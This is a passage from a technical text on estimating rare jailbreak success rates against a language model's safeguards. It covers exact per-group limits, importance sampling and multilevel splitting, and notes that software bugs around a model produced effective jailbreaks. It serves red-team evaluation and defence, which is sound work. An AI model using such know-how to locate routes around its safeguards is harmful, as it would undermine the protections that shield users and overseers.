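The bootstrap can hide this problem. With the weaker screen, about 77% of evaluations contain no failures in the unpromising group. Every resample within that group then has a failure rate of exactly zero, although the group contains a quarter of all working attacks. The exact upper limit for 250 attempts without a failure is 1.5%. After weighting, this group alone could contribute 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate, about the same as the upper limit on the overall rate after two failures in 500 ordinary attempts. An evaluator who needs a cautious upper limit therefore gains little from the extra failures, and should compute exact limits for each group and combine them.

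Importance sampling extends the idea from two groups to individual attacks. It draws attacks from a distribution that favours those likely to succeed, and weights each one by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The estimated failure rate is the average of weight times outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of these products divided by the square root of the number of attacks drawn.

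The estimate is unbiased if the new distribution can produce every attack that works and the evaluator knows both probabilities. The evaluator can get the probability of each text when a language model writes the attacks, but not when people do. The standard error is reliable only if no rare attack has a very large weight. If one does, the estimate is usually too low and the standard error too small until that attack appears in the sample, as in the group without failures. A bootstrap has the same problem because it resamples only the observed weights.

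### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs a score that shows how close an attack came to success, such as the number of target questions the model answered. The evaluator sets a series of increasing thresholds and estimates how often attacks reach the first, then starts from the attacks that reached it to estimate how often they reach the second, and so on. Multiplying these proportions gives the estimated failure rate.

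A failure rate of one in a million can be divided into six stages, each of which attacks pass 10% of the time. With 1,000 independent attempts per stage, the squared relative standard error of each estimated pass rate is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six squared errors add up to 0.054, so the product of the pass rates has a relative standard error of 23%. Splitting reaches this precision with 6,000 attempts, compared with about 18.5 million for plain sampling.

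The savings are smaller in practice because modified attacks resemble their originals. At each stage, the computer has to produce new attacks by modifying earlier ones, while keeping them a fair sample of all attacks that reach the threshold. If 1,000 modified attacks carry as much information as 200 independent ones, the relative standard error rises from 23% to 52%.

The score must also guide the search towards the failures that matter. Some attacks may go directly from complete refusal to full success, for example through a flaw in the software around the model, and a search that discards low-scoring attacks early could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues note that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during their testing.

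Because attacks in later stages share ancestors, an evaluator who resamples them individually will get an interval that is too narrow. A safer method is to repeat the procedure from the start several times and base the standard error on the variation between runs. The runs can still give similar but wrong estimates. If each run has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a second route to failure, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.
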